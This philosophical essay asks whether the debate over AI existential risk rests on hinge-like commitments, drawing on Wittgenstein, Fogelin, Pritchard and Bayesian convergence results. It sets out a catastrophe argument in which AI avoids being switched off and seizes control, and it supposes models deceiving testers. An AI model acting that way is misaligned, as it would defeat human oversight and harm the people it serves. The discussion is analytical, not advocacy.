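# Whether disputes over AI catastrophe rest on hinge-like commitments

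## Hinge commitments and the dispute over AI catastrophe

Informed people put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe anywhere from about one in a thousand to better than even. They usually mean an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. People in the AI industry call such an estimate "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the head of alignment science at Anthropic, a leading AI company, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Shendruk objects that no data support the figure. That is true, but the very low estimates also lack the kind of data Shendruk wants.

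Unease about AI has spread well beyond a small group of campaigners. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. A researcher can want that without expecting extinction, so the survey doesn't show how high researchers now put the risk. In this section, "concerned" refers to people who put the risk high and "skeptical" to people who put it low.

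The two sides have argued for years without changing each other's minds much. The question may just be hard and the evidence thin, or the two sides may hold different commitments that determine what each counts as evidence. Philosophers call such commitments hinges, and have studied for decades what happens when people don't share them.

### What a hinge is

The hinge image comes from *On Certainty*, notes the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote between late 1949 and 27 April 1951, two days before his death. His editors published a selection in 1969, and P. M. S. Hacker published a new edition and translation in 2025. In sections 341 to 343, Wittgenstein compares the things that nobody doubts during an inquiry to the hinges of a door. People can question and doubt some things only because they leave these others undoubted, just as a door can turn only if its hinges stay fixed.

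A historian dating an unsigned letter compares the handwriting, looks up the watermark, and finds out when the railway line that the writer mentions opened. She could be wrong about any of these, and she knows how to check them. She never checks whether the earth existed a hundred years ago, and it is hard to see how she could. A parish register from 1880 is evidence about 1880 only for somebody who already accepts that the register is old. Wittgenstein remarks that he would not know what someone who sincerely doubted the earth's past would still allow as evidence.

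A hinge differs from an ordinary belief in its relation to evidence. The historian thinks the letter dates from the 1850s because of the watermark, and she would change her mind if the watermark turned out to be forged. Her certainty that the earth has a past does not rest on evidence of this kind. Evidence for it would have to be more certain than the claim itself, and she has nothing more certain to offer. Ranalli (2018) describes this in *What is Deep Disagreement?* as one general argument that evidence cannot bear on hinges.

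A hinge is also not a guess. People who guess know that they are guessing, and would look the matter up if they had time. In section 343, Wittgenstein denies that we settle for assumptions merely because we can't investigate everything. Even with unlimited time and a large staff, the historian could not begin by establishing that there was a past, because she would have nothing left to establish it with.

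Even close allies disagree about what kind of thing a hinge is. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard (2024), in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, agree that knowledge rests on a certainty that is not itself knowledge. Moyal-Sharrock takes hinges to be rules, which, like rules of grammar, are neither true nor false. Pritchard, as Ranalli explains, thinks that hinges can be true or false but that nobody strictly believes them, because belief responds to evidence and hinges don't. The philosopher Crispin Wright holds that people have a default entitlement to trust their hinges without evidence. If a hinge is a rule and can't be true or false, it is unclear how two people could disagree about it.

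Some hinges prove less permanent than they looked. Ranalli lists among Wittgenstein's examples the conviction that no one has ever been far from the earth. Apollo 11 landed on the moon in July 1969, the year Wittgenstein's notes were published, and people gave up the conviction without losing their ability to reason. A looser term is therefore useful. A *hinge-like* commitment functions as a hinge within one field of inquiry, but a person could in principle give it up. If there are hinges under the AI dispute, they are presumably of this looser kind, since someone who stops thinking of intelligence as a single quantity can still reason about other things, such as the date of a letter.

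### Disagreements that argument cannot settle

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, the American philosopher Robert Fogelin (1985) used the hinge image to explain why some arguments make no progress. On his view, people in an ordinary argument share many beliefs and preferences, as well as procedures for settling their differences. For example, two baseball fans who disagree about whether Rod Carew hit more triples than George Brett the previous year can check the record book. If the book contains a mistake, fans know how to show it. But if one of them asks why anyone should trust record books at all, the other cannot answer within a conversation about baseball.

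For Fogelin, a disagreement is deep when it comes from a clash between such background principles. Heat and stubbornness don't make a disagreement deep. An impartial spectator could see if one side was just being stubborn, but in a deep disagreement both people may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous. His examples are abortion and affirmative action quotas. Opponents over abortion can agree on when a fetal heartbeat starts and when brain waves first appear, and still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. Opponents over quotas can agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree, because one side assumes that only individuals have moral claims and the other that groups have them too.

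Fogelin concludes from this that the conditions for arguing are missing in such cases, not just that argument fails to settle them. People go on using words like "proof" and "bias" after losing the common ground that gave those words their force. He doubts that identifying the hidden principle and discussing it openly would help, since any one principle rests on a whole system of claims, models and habits of thought that support each other, usually called a *worldview*. After reasons there is only persuasion, which Wittgenstein compares in section 612 to missionaries converting natives.

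If the AI dispute were deep in this sense, much current effort would be misplaced, because better forecasts and longer workshops would not bring the sides together. Governments could not wait for experts to agree. The Philosophers' Magazine raises a worse possibility about deep disagreements in general, which is that people who think they have no reasons left to offer may feel free to turn to manipulation.

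Fogelin warns that deep disagreements need not be common, and other philosophers reject his pessimism about resolving them. *Rationally irresolvable disagreement* lists Lugg, Feldman and Matheson among those who deny that depth makes a dispute rationally irresolvable. Ranalli thinks the definition of deep disagreement should leave this question open. Two people who find no common ground might still be able to respond rationally, for example by each becoming less confident. Both of Fogelin's worked examples are moral, but the dispute over AI is mostly about what will happen, so a deep disagreement over a matter of fact is a better model.

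### Two accounts of what makes a disagreement deep

Philosophers' standard example of deep disagreement is the dispute over young-earth creationism. In Ranalli's version, Henry cites the Bible to argue that the earth is no more than 6,000 years old, while his neighbor Richard cites geology to argue that it is far older. At least one of them is wrong. Each offers reasons, but neither is persuaded by the other's. Their dispute also spreads to fossils, dating methods and whether scientists are honest. *Belief beyond reason* gives persistence and spread as marks of deep disagreement that philosophers generally accept, even though they disagree about how to define it.

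On one account, Henry and Richard have different hinges. Richard takes it for granted that the earth has a very long past, which the methods of geology presuppose, and Henry doesn't. If they disagree about whether a particular rock is a million years old, their dispute is a proxy for this larger one. Two geologists might disagree about the same rock in the same words, but theirs would be a shallow disagreement about mineral composition. We therefore can't tell whether a dispute is deep from the disputed sentence alone, and this also applies to "AI will cause a catastrophe".

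On the rival account, Richard and Henry disagree about *fundamental epistemic principles*, which are basic rules about which sources and methods to trust. To learn about the distant past, Richard relies on the fossil and historical record, while Henry relies on the holy book. A principle is fundamental when nobody can show that it is reliable without using the very method it recommends, as when Henry defends scripture by quoting scripture. Richard is arguably better placed because he can defend fossils with physics, but his reasons for trusting observation are also circular in the end. Michael Lynch (2016), in *After the Spade Turns*, uses another of Wittgenstein's images, the spade that turns on hitting bedrock, to describe the point at which a person has no further reason to offer that is more certain than the claim itself. Tests for distinguishing bedrock from stubbornness come next.

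Both accounts have problems. If reasons cannot support or undermine hinges, it is odd that Henry and Richard are both so sure they are presenting evidence. The principles account looks too narrow, because two people could share every rule of evidence and still disagree deeply over whether persons have moral status. Ranalli concludes that both accounts are inadequate as they stand. We do not need to choose between them here. The hinge account gives us reason to look for a claim about the world that one side never thinks to question, and the principles account gives us reason to look for a rule of evidence, such as how much a chain of reasoning should weigh against a track record.

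### The argument, and where skeptics get off

The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors reduce the case for AI catastrophe to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A longer version of the argument makes it easier to see where people disagree.

1. People will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.
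2. At least some of these systems will pursue goals that differ from what people want.
3. People will fail to notice the difference, or fail to correct it in time.
4. The systems will use their advantage to take control of things that people need in order to survive.
5. The harm will be irreversible.

Many concerned people expect premise 1 to come true sooner through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. This would also support premise 3, since it leaves less time for correction. Skeptics who don't accept premise 1 doubt that skill at many separate tasks adds up to one general ability, or that current methods can produce new explanations rather than recombine old ones.

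Premise 2 rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Skeptics reply that the methods that make AI systems more capable may also make them better at doing what people want.

At premise 3, people concerned about catastrophe argue that a system with a goal has a motive to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. Skeptics tend to see the system as a piece of engineering that people test and repair when they find faults. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found the same split among AI experts, with some picturing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. Other skeptics accept the argument up to premise 4 or 5 but say that institutions would push back, or that the damage, however terrible, would leave survivors who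 rebuild.

Some critics reject this style of reasoning from the start. In a position paper, the advocacy organization AlgorithmWatch argues that it turns a speculative assumption about future AI into a given to which every other policy must adjust, and that its mathematical form hides how little anyone knows.

Suppose one person gives each of the five premises a 90 percent chance, granting the ones before it. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Another person gives each premise 25 percent and arrives at 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. These numbers are invented and cover only this one route to catastrophe, but they are roughly the two ends of the range, and neither person has made an extreme judgment at any step. So the size of the gap alone is no evidence of a clash of hinges. It would be more telling to know whether a person has five separate reasons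 for five low numbers or is using one reason five times, such as a settled sense that things of this kind don't happen.

### Three candidates

Some testimony supports the settled sense. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* reports that most machine-learning researchers don't seem to hold worked-out beliefs that imply AI will go well. They seem to treat "going well" as the default until there is overwhelming evidence against it. A hinge-like commitment would look roughly like this from outside, though this is a concerned writer's description of the other side. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* likewise presents the debate as one about how to reason under radical uncertainty.

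*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how guests on the Lex Fridman podcast argue about AI, gives a more ordinary explanation, that the two sides have different causal models and make different forecasts. But it also cites their different conceptions of intelligence and control, which could easily include a hinge commitment.

Three commitments look like the best candidates for hinges. The first is that the future resembles the past. Skeptics assume this when they point out that no earlier technology has ended humanity, and Wittgenstein thought people rely on it without needing grounds for it. The second is that intelligence is a single quantity, so that a machine could have more of it than any person, much as people have more of it than chimpanzees. The third is that abstract argument can be trusted, even when it leads by plausible steps to an event nobody has seen.

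## How to tell a bedrock disagreement from one that only looks like it

The dispute over AI catastrophe has persisted and spread to neighboring questions, as deep disagreements do, but so have some disputes in which nobody holds a hinge. *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, by Jern, Chang and Kemp, studies Bayesian reasoners, idealized people who revise their probabilities exactly as the rules of probability require. Two such reasoners can see the same evidence and grow more confident in opposite conclusions, which happened fairly often in the paper's simulations. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that public information can push Bayesians to opposite extremes on several issues at once, while each person's views on those issues come to fit together better. An observer would probably call the resulting disagreement a clash of worldviews.

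We therefore learn little from how long the two sides have argued or how many topics they have argued about. We need to know what part a commitment plays in the reasoning of the people who hold it. In *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, Pritchard (2021) holds that people are as certain of a hinge as they are of anything, but rarely put it into words and show it mostly in how they act. For example, a philosophy student who realizes that she has no rational basis for thinking she has hands will still use them to take notes.

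### Five tests

It is hard to tell from outside how certain another person is. It is easier to ask them the five questions below, or to look for answers in what they have written. The questions are a working set compiled for this report from what philosophers have written about hinges and about disputes that resemble hinge disputes. No philosopher offers them together.

1. Can the holder name a finding that would lower their confidence in the commitment? For a hinge, no.
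2. Does the commitment decide what counts as evidence? For a hinge, yes.
3. Is there anything the holder is more certain of that would support it? For a hinge, no.
4. Does the dispute survive when both sides replace the contested word? For a hinge, yes.
5. Have people who once held the commitment given it up for reasons they can state? For a hinge, rarely.

Almost everyone in the AI debate can name something that would change their estimate of the risk, so it is better to ask what would change the commitment behind the estimate. Johnson's *Deep Disagreement, Hinge Commitments, and Intellectual Humility* describes a Christian, Alex, who opposes abortion because she believes that God implants a soul at conception. Alex may listen to many arguments about abortion, and some might change her mind, but she is closed to any argument that questions her belief about the soul. Johnson calls this a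 blind spot for reasons. A skeptic about AI may have one too. The skeptic might say that their estimate would rise if an AI system killed ten thousand people. But they would be assuming that small disasters come before large ones, and we would have to ask separately what could change that assumption.

The finding must also be one that could turn up in time to be useful. This rules out a skeptic's answer that only the catastrophe itself would convince them, and a concerned person's answer that they would relax only after a thousand years of safe superintelligence. Some people refuse to name a finding because they like to argue, but Johnson doesn't count that as deep disagreement, since they aren't trying to work out what it is rational to believe.

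We can test whether a commitment decides what counts as evidence by imagining that a person drops it and seeing how much else they would have to drop. Ranalli quotes Crispin Wright's suggestion that anyone who doubts a hinge has to doubt the way we assess beliefs, as well as particular beliefs. A forecaster who stops believing that AI progress will slow next year has to revise a few estimates, but one who stops believing that past records are any guide to the future has no obvious way to make estimates at all.

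Philosophers disagree about whether a hinge has to stay fixed for all purposes. As Johnson explains, Wright and Michael Williams seem to tie hinges to a particular inquiry. On Williams's view, the claim that the world is more than five minutes old is a hinge for historians, but not for philosophers discussing radical skepticism. Pritchard thinks a person who has a hinge has it in every context. The looser, hinge-like commitments that might underlie the AI dispute fit the view of Wright and Williams better, since someone might rely on such a commitment when forecasting technology and never need it elsewhere.

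The question about more certain support comes from the argument that evidence for a hinge would have to be more certain than the hinge itself. Johnson finds the principle behind this argument in Pritchard's work, calls it the rational grounding principle, and applies it to reasons for doubt as well as reasons for belief. Normally we are no more certain of our eyesight than of having hands, so looking at our hands adds no support for the belief that we have them. But someone who wakes up in hospital after a serious car accident may look down to check, and Pritchard thinks that what they see then gives them a good reason to believe they have hands. The same sentence can express a hinge in one situation and an ordinary belief in another, so we have to apply the test to a particular person at a particular time.

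Someone who can't give a reason they are more certain of than the belief itself may just be bad at explaining a skill, so this inability does not by itself show that the belief is a hinge. Experienced chicken sexers can be quite sure that a day-old chick is male while being less sure what they are going by, but their belief about the chick is not a hinge. An AI researcher with a strong hunch that current methods will soon stall may be in the same position.

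Johnson points out that people also go on disagreeing because they are talking past each other without realizing it. To check for this, both sides can stop using the contested word and say what they mean in other terms. Suppose one person puts the chance of an "AI catastrophe" at 15 percent, meaning any accident that kills a million people, and another puts it at 1 percent, meaning only extinction. If both would give 15 percent for the accident and 1 percent for extinction, they never disagreed. If they still differ after replacing the word, the disagreement is real, though it may be shallow.

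Johnson gives the example of Derek Black, whose father founded Stormfront, the first and largest white nationalist website. Black grew up learning that America was for white Europeans and that everyone else would eventually have to leave. Johnson thinks these views were plausibly hinges for Black, who later abandoned them. People can therefore lose a hinge, and how they give up a commitment can help show whether it was one. If many people drop a commitment and all point to the same finding, they were probably treating the commitment as an ordinary belief. If they say that a lot of other things changed and the commitment gradually stopped seeming obvious, that is closer to how Pritchard thinks people lose hinges. These accounts are fairly weak evidence, because people tidy up their reasons afterwards.

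### Four look-alikes

Four ordinary kinds of dispute can look like a disagreement over hinge commitments. The two sides may use a word differently, value different things, or disagree about how strong the evidence is, or one side may start from an extreme probability. Replacing the contested word usually exposes a dispute about words, but the other three kinds are harder to expose.

Two people can seem to disagree about AI risk when they agree about what will happen and differ only in their values. Suppose both put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 percent, and both are considering a delay in AI development that would remove the risk. One counts mainly the people alive today and thinks extinction would be 50 times as bad as the delay. The other also counts future generations and thinks it would be 500 times as bad. For the first person, the expected harm from going ahead is 0.01 × 50,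 or half the harm of the delay, so the delay isn't worth it. For the second, it is 0.01 × 500, or five times the harm of the delay, so the delay is worth it.

To tell whether two people disagree about probabilities or about values, we can ask both how likely a plainly described event is, and then ask separately what they would give up to prevent it. A difference in values may also be bedrock, as Fogelin thought it was in the case of abortion, but then the disagreement is moral and no forecast will settle it.

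An extreme prior is easy to mistake for a hinge. A *prior* is the probability that a person gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. Someone whose prior for AI catastrophe is one in a million can look immovable. If a report convinces them that catastrophe is ten times as likely as they thought, their probability rises to about one in a hundred thousand. They will still say in conversation that it isn't going to happen, even though they have responded fully to the evidence.

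People can also start from the same prior and disagree about how strongly a finding supports a claim. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the probability of the finding if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the finding doesn't favor either side, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the claim.

### What shared evidence does to 20 percent and 0.12 percent

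In a study that had concerned and skeptical people argue for eight weeks, the concerned group's typical estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. Updating is simpler with odds, because a person's new odds are their old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The two estimates are odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, so the concerned person's odds are about 208 times the skeptic's.

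Now suppose five independent findings come in, and both people agree that each is three times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. Together, the findings multiply each person's odds by 3⁵, or 243. The concerned person's odds rise from 1:4 to about 61:1, or 98 percent. The skeptic's rise from 1:832 to about 1:3.4, or 23 percent. The table shows how both estimates change over ten such findings.

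| Findings so far | Concerned person | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 1.1% | 68.2 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 8.9% | 86.4 |
| 5 | 98.4% | 22.6% | 75.8 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 88.7% | 11.2 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.4 |

The two people agree about every finding, and the concerned person's odds stay 208 times the skeptic's throughout. But the gap between their probabilities more than quadruples before it closes, so anyone who stopped watching after four findings would wrongly conclude that they were reasoning by different rules. After five findings, the skeptic is slightly above the point where the concerned person began, so their initial difference was worth just under five findings of this strength.

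The skeptic might instead think each finding is only 1.1 times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. Five findings then multiply the skeptic's odds by about 1.6, which leaves the skeptic near 0.19 percent while the concerned person is at 98 percent. Reaching 20 percent would take the skeptic about 56 such findings. If the skeptic reads each finding as mildly reassuring, with a ratio of 0.8, perhaps because it shows that testers catch problems early, five of them lower the skeptic's estimate to about 0.04 percent.

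The calculation depends on the findings being independent. Five news stories about one laboratory test should count as one finding. A skeptic who says the alarming results all come from the same few laboratories using similar methods is making an ordinary, checkable point.

These findings are invented, but they suggest how to tell the cases apart in practice. Before a result comes in, both people should say by what ratio it would change their odds. If they name similar ratios, they disagree about the prior. If they name different ratios, we can ask why. Someone who answers 1.1 because AI companies profit from making their products look powerful has given a reason that people can investigate. Someone who answers that no laboratory test could ever bear on what happens in the world may hold a commitment that determines what they count as evidence.

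### When evidence must bring people together

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, on one condition, two Bayesians who keep seeing the same evidence must converge in their predictions. Each starts with a probability for every course the observations might take. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain that the two must agree on which events are possible, meaning that neither gives zero probability to an event to which the other gives a positive probability. They can otherwise differ as much as they like over how probable an event is. As the shared evidence grows, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks toward zero, and both can be certain in advance that it will.

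The condition can also hold in only one direction, when one person rules out things that the other allows but not the reverse. According to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, the guarantee then holds only under the beliefs of the person who rules out more. The other person has no such assurance, because something the first person has ruled out may happen.

A skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 percent has not ruled it out, so the number alone doesn't violate Blackwell and Dubins's condition. Someone who put it at exactly zero could never update, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Hardly anyone in the AI debate would write down zero. But a person who never thinks to question a hinge reasons much as if its denial had zero probability, whatever number they might give if asked.

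The theorem sets no limit on how long agreement will take, and people have only so much evidence and so many years. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that a finite amount of shared evidence can leave two ideally rational people in disagreement, or even further apart than before. Even with endless evidence, some rational pairs can polarize, because rational people need not agree on what is possible.

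The theorem is also about predicting further observations, whereas in the AI dispute those observations are only signs of the outcome in question. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, consider two people who watch the same series of signals to learn which of two states the world is in. If both know how often each signal occurs in each state, they will eventually learn the state and agree by counting signals. If they are slightly unsure how often the signals occur in each state, the count still settles on a frequency, but either state could have produced it. Each person then has to judge how much more likely that frequency is in one state than in the other, and further counting won't help them.

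Suppose AI models deceive their testers in 30 percent of trials, and after many thousands of trials nobody disputes the figure. The concerned person thinks this rate is ten times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't, and so raises their probability of catastrophe from 20 percent to about 71 percent. The skeptic thinks the rate is equally likely either way, since testers work hard to provoke deception, and stays at 0.12 percent. The two now agree completely about what the next thousand trials will show, as Blackwell and Dubins proved they would, but this agreement does not bring their estimates of catastrophe any closer.

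Acemoglu and colleagues show that whenever two people who know how to read the signals would come to agree, some vanishingly small doubt about how to read them would leave both almost certain that they will end up far apart. Each expects to learn the truth and expects the other to miss it. Not every such doubt has this effect. In their main example, agreement breaks down if people leave a fair amount of probability for very surprising frequencies, but it survives if that probability falls away as fast as in a normal distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that two people can hold nearly the same view for a long time and separate later, when they begin to use finer details of the evidence.

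One of their examples helps explain why more alarming results may not persuade a skeptic. Inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites in a country will suspect a secret weapons program. If they find residue everywhere they look, they will start to doubt their instruments rather than conclude that every building is a nuclear facility. Relatedly, Suen (2025) concludes in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* that when people are unsure how biased public information is, and disagree about it, their opinions can easily stay apart or polarize. In the AI debate, skeptics suspect companies of exaggerating what their systems can do, while concerned people suspect them of playing down the dangers.

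Doubt about how to read a signal is not a hinge, because people can investigate it (for example, by checking whether a test exaggerates deception) and can say what would satisfy them. But such doubt can prolong a dispute as much as a clash of hinges would, so the long stalemate over AI risk is only weak evidence that the two sides disagree at bedrock.

### Whether reasons can reach a hinge

Argument may still be useful even if some disputes about AI rest on hinges. Pritchard accepts that giving someone reasons against a hinge achieves nothing, but he thinks people can approach it indirectly, or "side-on". He bases this on the view that everyone has one overarching commitment, which is that they are not radically and fundamentally mistaken in their beliefs. A person's particular hinges are what this general commitment amounts to, given everything else they believe. That is why one person's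 hinge is that she is speaking Chinese and another's is that he is speaking English.

Hinges change when people's other beliefs change. Most people today would find it absurd to wonder whether they had ever been to the moon. Pritchard imagines a later generation for whom space travel is so common that the question is like asking an Englishman whether he has ever been to Norwich. The Englishman is fairly sure he hasn't, but his parents might have driven through it on a childhood holiday. Nobody would have to argue that generation out of a hinge, because they would have grown up with different beliefs about travel.

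The two sides also always share some hinges, because otherwise they could not understand each other well enough to disagree. The advice is therefore to use this common ground to work on the beliefs around the disputed hinge, rather than on the hinge itself. Suppose a skeptic finds it unthinkable that a machine could take control of anything important. A concerned person could leave that claim aside and discuss which decisions banks and armies already leave to software, how often anyone checks them, and what taking those decisions back would involve. The skeptic's views on these questions may respond to evidence in the normal way. Pritchard warns that the process is slow, and the concerned person may be the one who changes their mind.

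Critics think Pritchard makes this sound too easy. *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning* objects that he assumes people evaluate reasons in much the same way despite their different hinges. Lavorerio (2021), in *The Fundamental Model of Deep Disagreements*, makes a similar complaint using the science educator Bill Nye, who debated the creationist Ken Ham in 2014. Nye says he has read the Bible twice. Lavorerio thinks he considered it but found nothing in it that he could regard as evidence about the origin of the earth. If people disagree that much about what evidence is, they have few ways to change each other's surrounding beliefs.

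This is a serious problem for Nye and Ham, but probably a smaller one for the AI dispute. Concerned and skeptical people mostly read the same research papers and accept the same test scores, even when they disagree about what the scores mean. Neither side relies on a book that the other refuses to treat as evidence, so the indirect route should be more open to them than to a creationist and a geologist.

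Whether hinge disputes can be resolved rationally depends partly on what counts as a rational resolution. Ranalli separates the question of whether argument can bring two people to agree from that of what each should believe once they know they disagree. Both might respond reasonably and still disagree as much as before. Ranalli argues elsewhere that the prospects for a rational resolution also depend on which theory of hinges is right. If hinges are rules, or if nobody can strictly believe them, it is hard to see how reasons could settle a dispute about them. Wright's theory leaves more room for a rational resolution because, as Johnson notes, people lose their entitlement to trust a hinge once they have reason to think it false.

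A woman might say she doesn't trust induction, the practice of expecting unobserved cases to be like observed ones, yet still set her alarm, buy the bread that agreed with her last week and expect the stairs to hold. She relies on induction in everything she does, so she has good reason to give up her stated distrust, and the person arguing with her has no matching reason to give way. Their dispute over a hinge can be resolved rationally because she was already committed to what the other person was defending. Two people who had each built their lives around opposite hinges could not resolve their dispute this way.

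Some philosophers suggest that both sides should suspend judgment or at least become less confident. It isn't clear what that would mean for probabilities. If the people at 20 percent and 0.12 percent average their probabilities, they arrive at about 10 percent. If they instead take the geometric mean of their odds, which treats every tenfold difference as the same size, they arrive at about 1.7 percent. They would first have to agree on a method, and each side has an obvious reason to prefer a different one.

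### Objections to looking for bedrock

In *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, Melchior (2024) favors dropping the notion of deep disagreement. Philosophers have tested definitions of it against their intuitions about examples, as they do for knowledge. That makes sense for knowledge, because people use the word every day and largely agree on clear cases. But "deep disagreement" is a technical term that Fogelin introduced in 1985, and nobody had intuitions about it before then. Some philosophers now use it for disputes that are hard to resolve, and others for disputes about profound questions. Melchior recommends studying disputes about hinges, disputes about basic rules of evidence, and disputes that reason cannot resolve, each under its own name.

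We can accept nearly all of this. The five tests don't use the word "deep" and would work just as well if philosophers abandoned it. The tests can also give mixed results. For example, people might use a commitment to decide what counts as evidence and still give it up for reasons they can state. Following Melchior, we should report both facts rather than argue about whether the commitment was really deep.

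Melchior also distinguishes two ways a dispute can be rationally irresolvable. It is objectively irresolvable if no rule of rationality would bring the two sides to agreement if they followed it. It is subjectively irresolvable if the two sides can't reach agreement while following their own beliefs about rationality and evidence, which may be mistaken. The five tests mostly concern the subjective kind. That kind matters to a government waiting for AI experts to agree, because even a perfect rule won't produce agreement if half of the experts reject it.

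Lavorerio's objection is harder to accommodate. It targets the assumption, common to most theories of deep disagreement, that two people differ over a claim because they differ over something more fundamental. Lavorerio argues that if the dispute over creationism came down to whether to trust the Bible, the debaters should spend their time on that question. Nye instead spent most of his time on the evidence for evolution, and Ham reinterpreted that evidence rather than dismissing it. Ham would agree that the best explanation of the fossil record is a good guide to the distant past, but he thinks the best explanation is a young earth.

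Lavorerio's other example is a dispute within science. The biochemist Michael Behe argues that some biological systems stop working if they lose any one of their parts, and so could not have evolved from simpler working versions. His opponents use the same laboratory methods and accept the same facts about existing systems, such as the one that makes blood clot, but disagree with him about whether a simpler ancestor could have worked. Lavorerio looks for a hinge under this dispute and finds none. Behe's opponents don't all assume that a designer is not a scientific hypothesis, since some of them believe in God and don't rule out a designer on principle. Behe's side may assume that evolution builds complex organisms only by adding parts one at a time, with each ancestor doing the same job. That assumption is central to the dispute, but it is an interpretation of one biological theory and far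 too specific to be a hinge.

One dispute can be a proxy for another, as the argument over the age of a rock was for Henry and Richard. Alex can likewise argue about abortion all evening without anyone mentioning the soul. So Nye and Ham could have had conflicting hinges even though they talked about fossils. But anyone who is free to suppose a hidden hinge can suppose one under every dispute, including the one over Behe. The tests are meant to prevent that, so they have to be able to come out negative. Most of the AI dispute might turn out to be like the dispute over Behe, with people who share methods disagreeing about a hypothetical case.

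Lavorerio's search also shows that a candidate hinge can be too specific. People can probably test a commitment as specific as the assumption about adding parts one at a time, so it will not work as a hinge. The three candidates in the AI dispute are broad enough to avoid this problem, but they may be so broad that both sides hold them. If both sides believe that the future resembles the past, for example, that belief can't explain why they disagree.

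## The view that the two sides hold rival worldviews

Some people in the AI debate already describe it as a clash of worldviews, most fully Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society a great deal, but over decades, because people and organizations adapt slowly. They also think people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They reject the label "AI skeptics", but they belong on the skeptical side here because they consider a catastrophe from misaligned AI by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

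Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is usually contrasted with *AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks earlier in which AI takes over AI research and soon far outstrips people. They tell readers that they are "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and they don't try to refute the scenario point by point. A critic objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that they then defend propositions anyway. They do, but people can defend many separate claims that all belong to one outlook, and we still need to know how closely the claims depend on each other.

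### How a worldview holds together

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain that a worldview consists of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, ways of finding things out, predictions and possibly values. These parts are tightly connected and reinforce each other.

Their own view shows how this works. They assume that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, rather than when a laboratory develops it, so they avoid the word "superintelligence" and discuss what people can do with AI. For evidence, they look more at how much people use AI at work than at test scores. This evidence suggests to them that AI is spreading slowly, which supports their prediction of gradual change. Gradual change would give people time to decide how to deploy AI, which is close to what they assumed at the start. *AI 2027* has a bundle too. It treats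 advanced AI as something that acts for itself, so it focuses on how much AI research such systems can do and presents scenarios of what happens when they can do all of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor find that many readers consider their thesis almost a tautology. The thesis is only that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, which many people already believed without having put it into words. But Narayanan and Kapoor add that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Someone concerned about AI catastrophe might find it just as obvious that machines able to do everything the best people can do, only faster and cheaper, would transform the world.

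Two tautologies can't contradict each other. "Either it will rain tomorrow or it won't" is true whatever the weather, so it can't conflict with any other truth. If the two statements about AI do conflict in practice, at least one side must be adding a claim about the world without noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to add that AI will remain something people deploy, while the concerned person seems to add that somebody can build such machines fairly soon. These unnoticed claims are probably the best reason to suspect a hinge-like commitment, since Pritchard thinks people rarely put their hinges into words. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly complain, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, that someone steeped in the superintelligence view might not realize that another coherent view exists.

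### Whether there can be a middle position

If the parts of each worldview depend closely on one another, anyone who combines parts of both may end up with an inconsistent view. Suppose someone expects AI by 2030 that learns and adapts as well as the best people, but expects the economy to absorb it as slowly as it absorbed electricity. Much of the delay with earlier technologies came from people having to learn new methods and reorganize their work. Machines that learned and adapted so well could do a lot of this themselves, so this person would need some other reason to expect a delay. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this interdependence applies to their own worldview, and they expect that if they are wrong, they are wrong wholesale rather than slightly.

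But people can also be in the middle because they aren't sure which worldview is right. Someone can give *AI 2027*'s picture a 30 percent chance and the normal-technology picture a 70 percent chance without mixing the two, just as a doctor can be undecided between two diagnoses without believing in a disease halfway between them. Many moderate estimates of the risk from AI probably reflect this kind of uncertainty.

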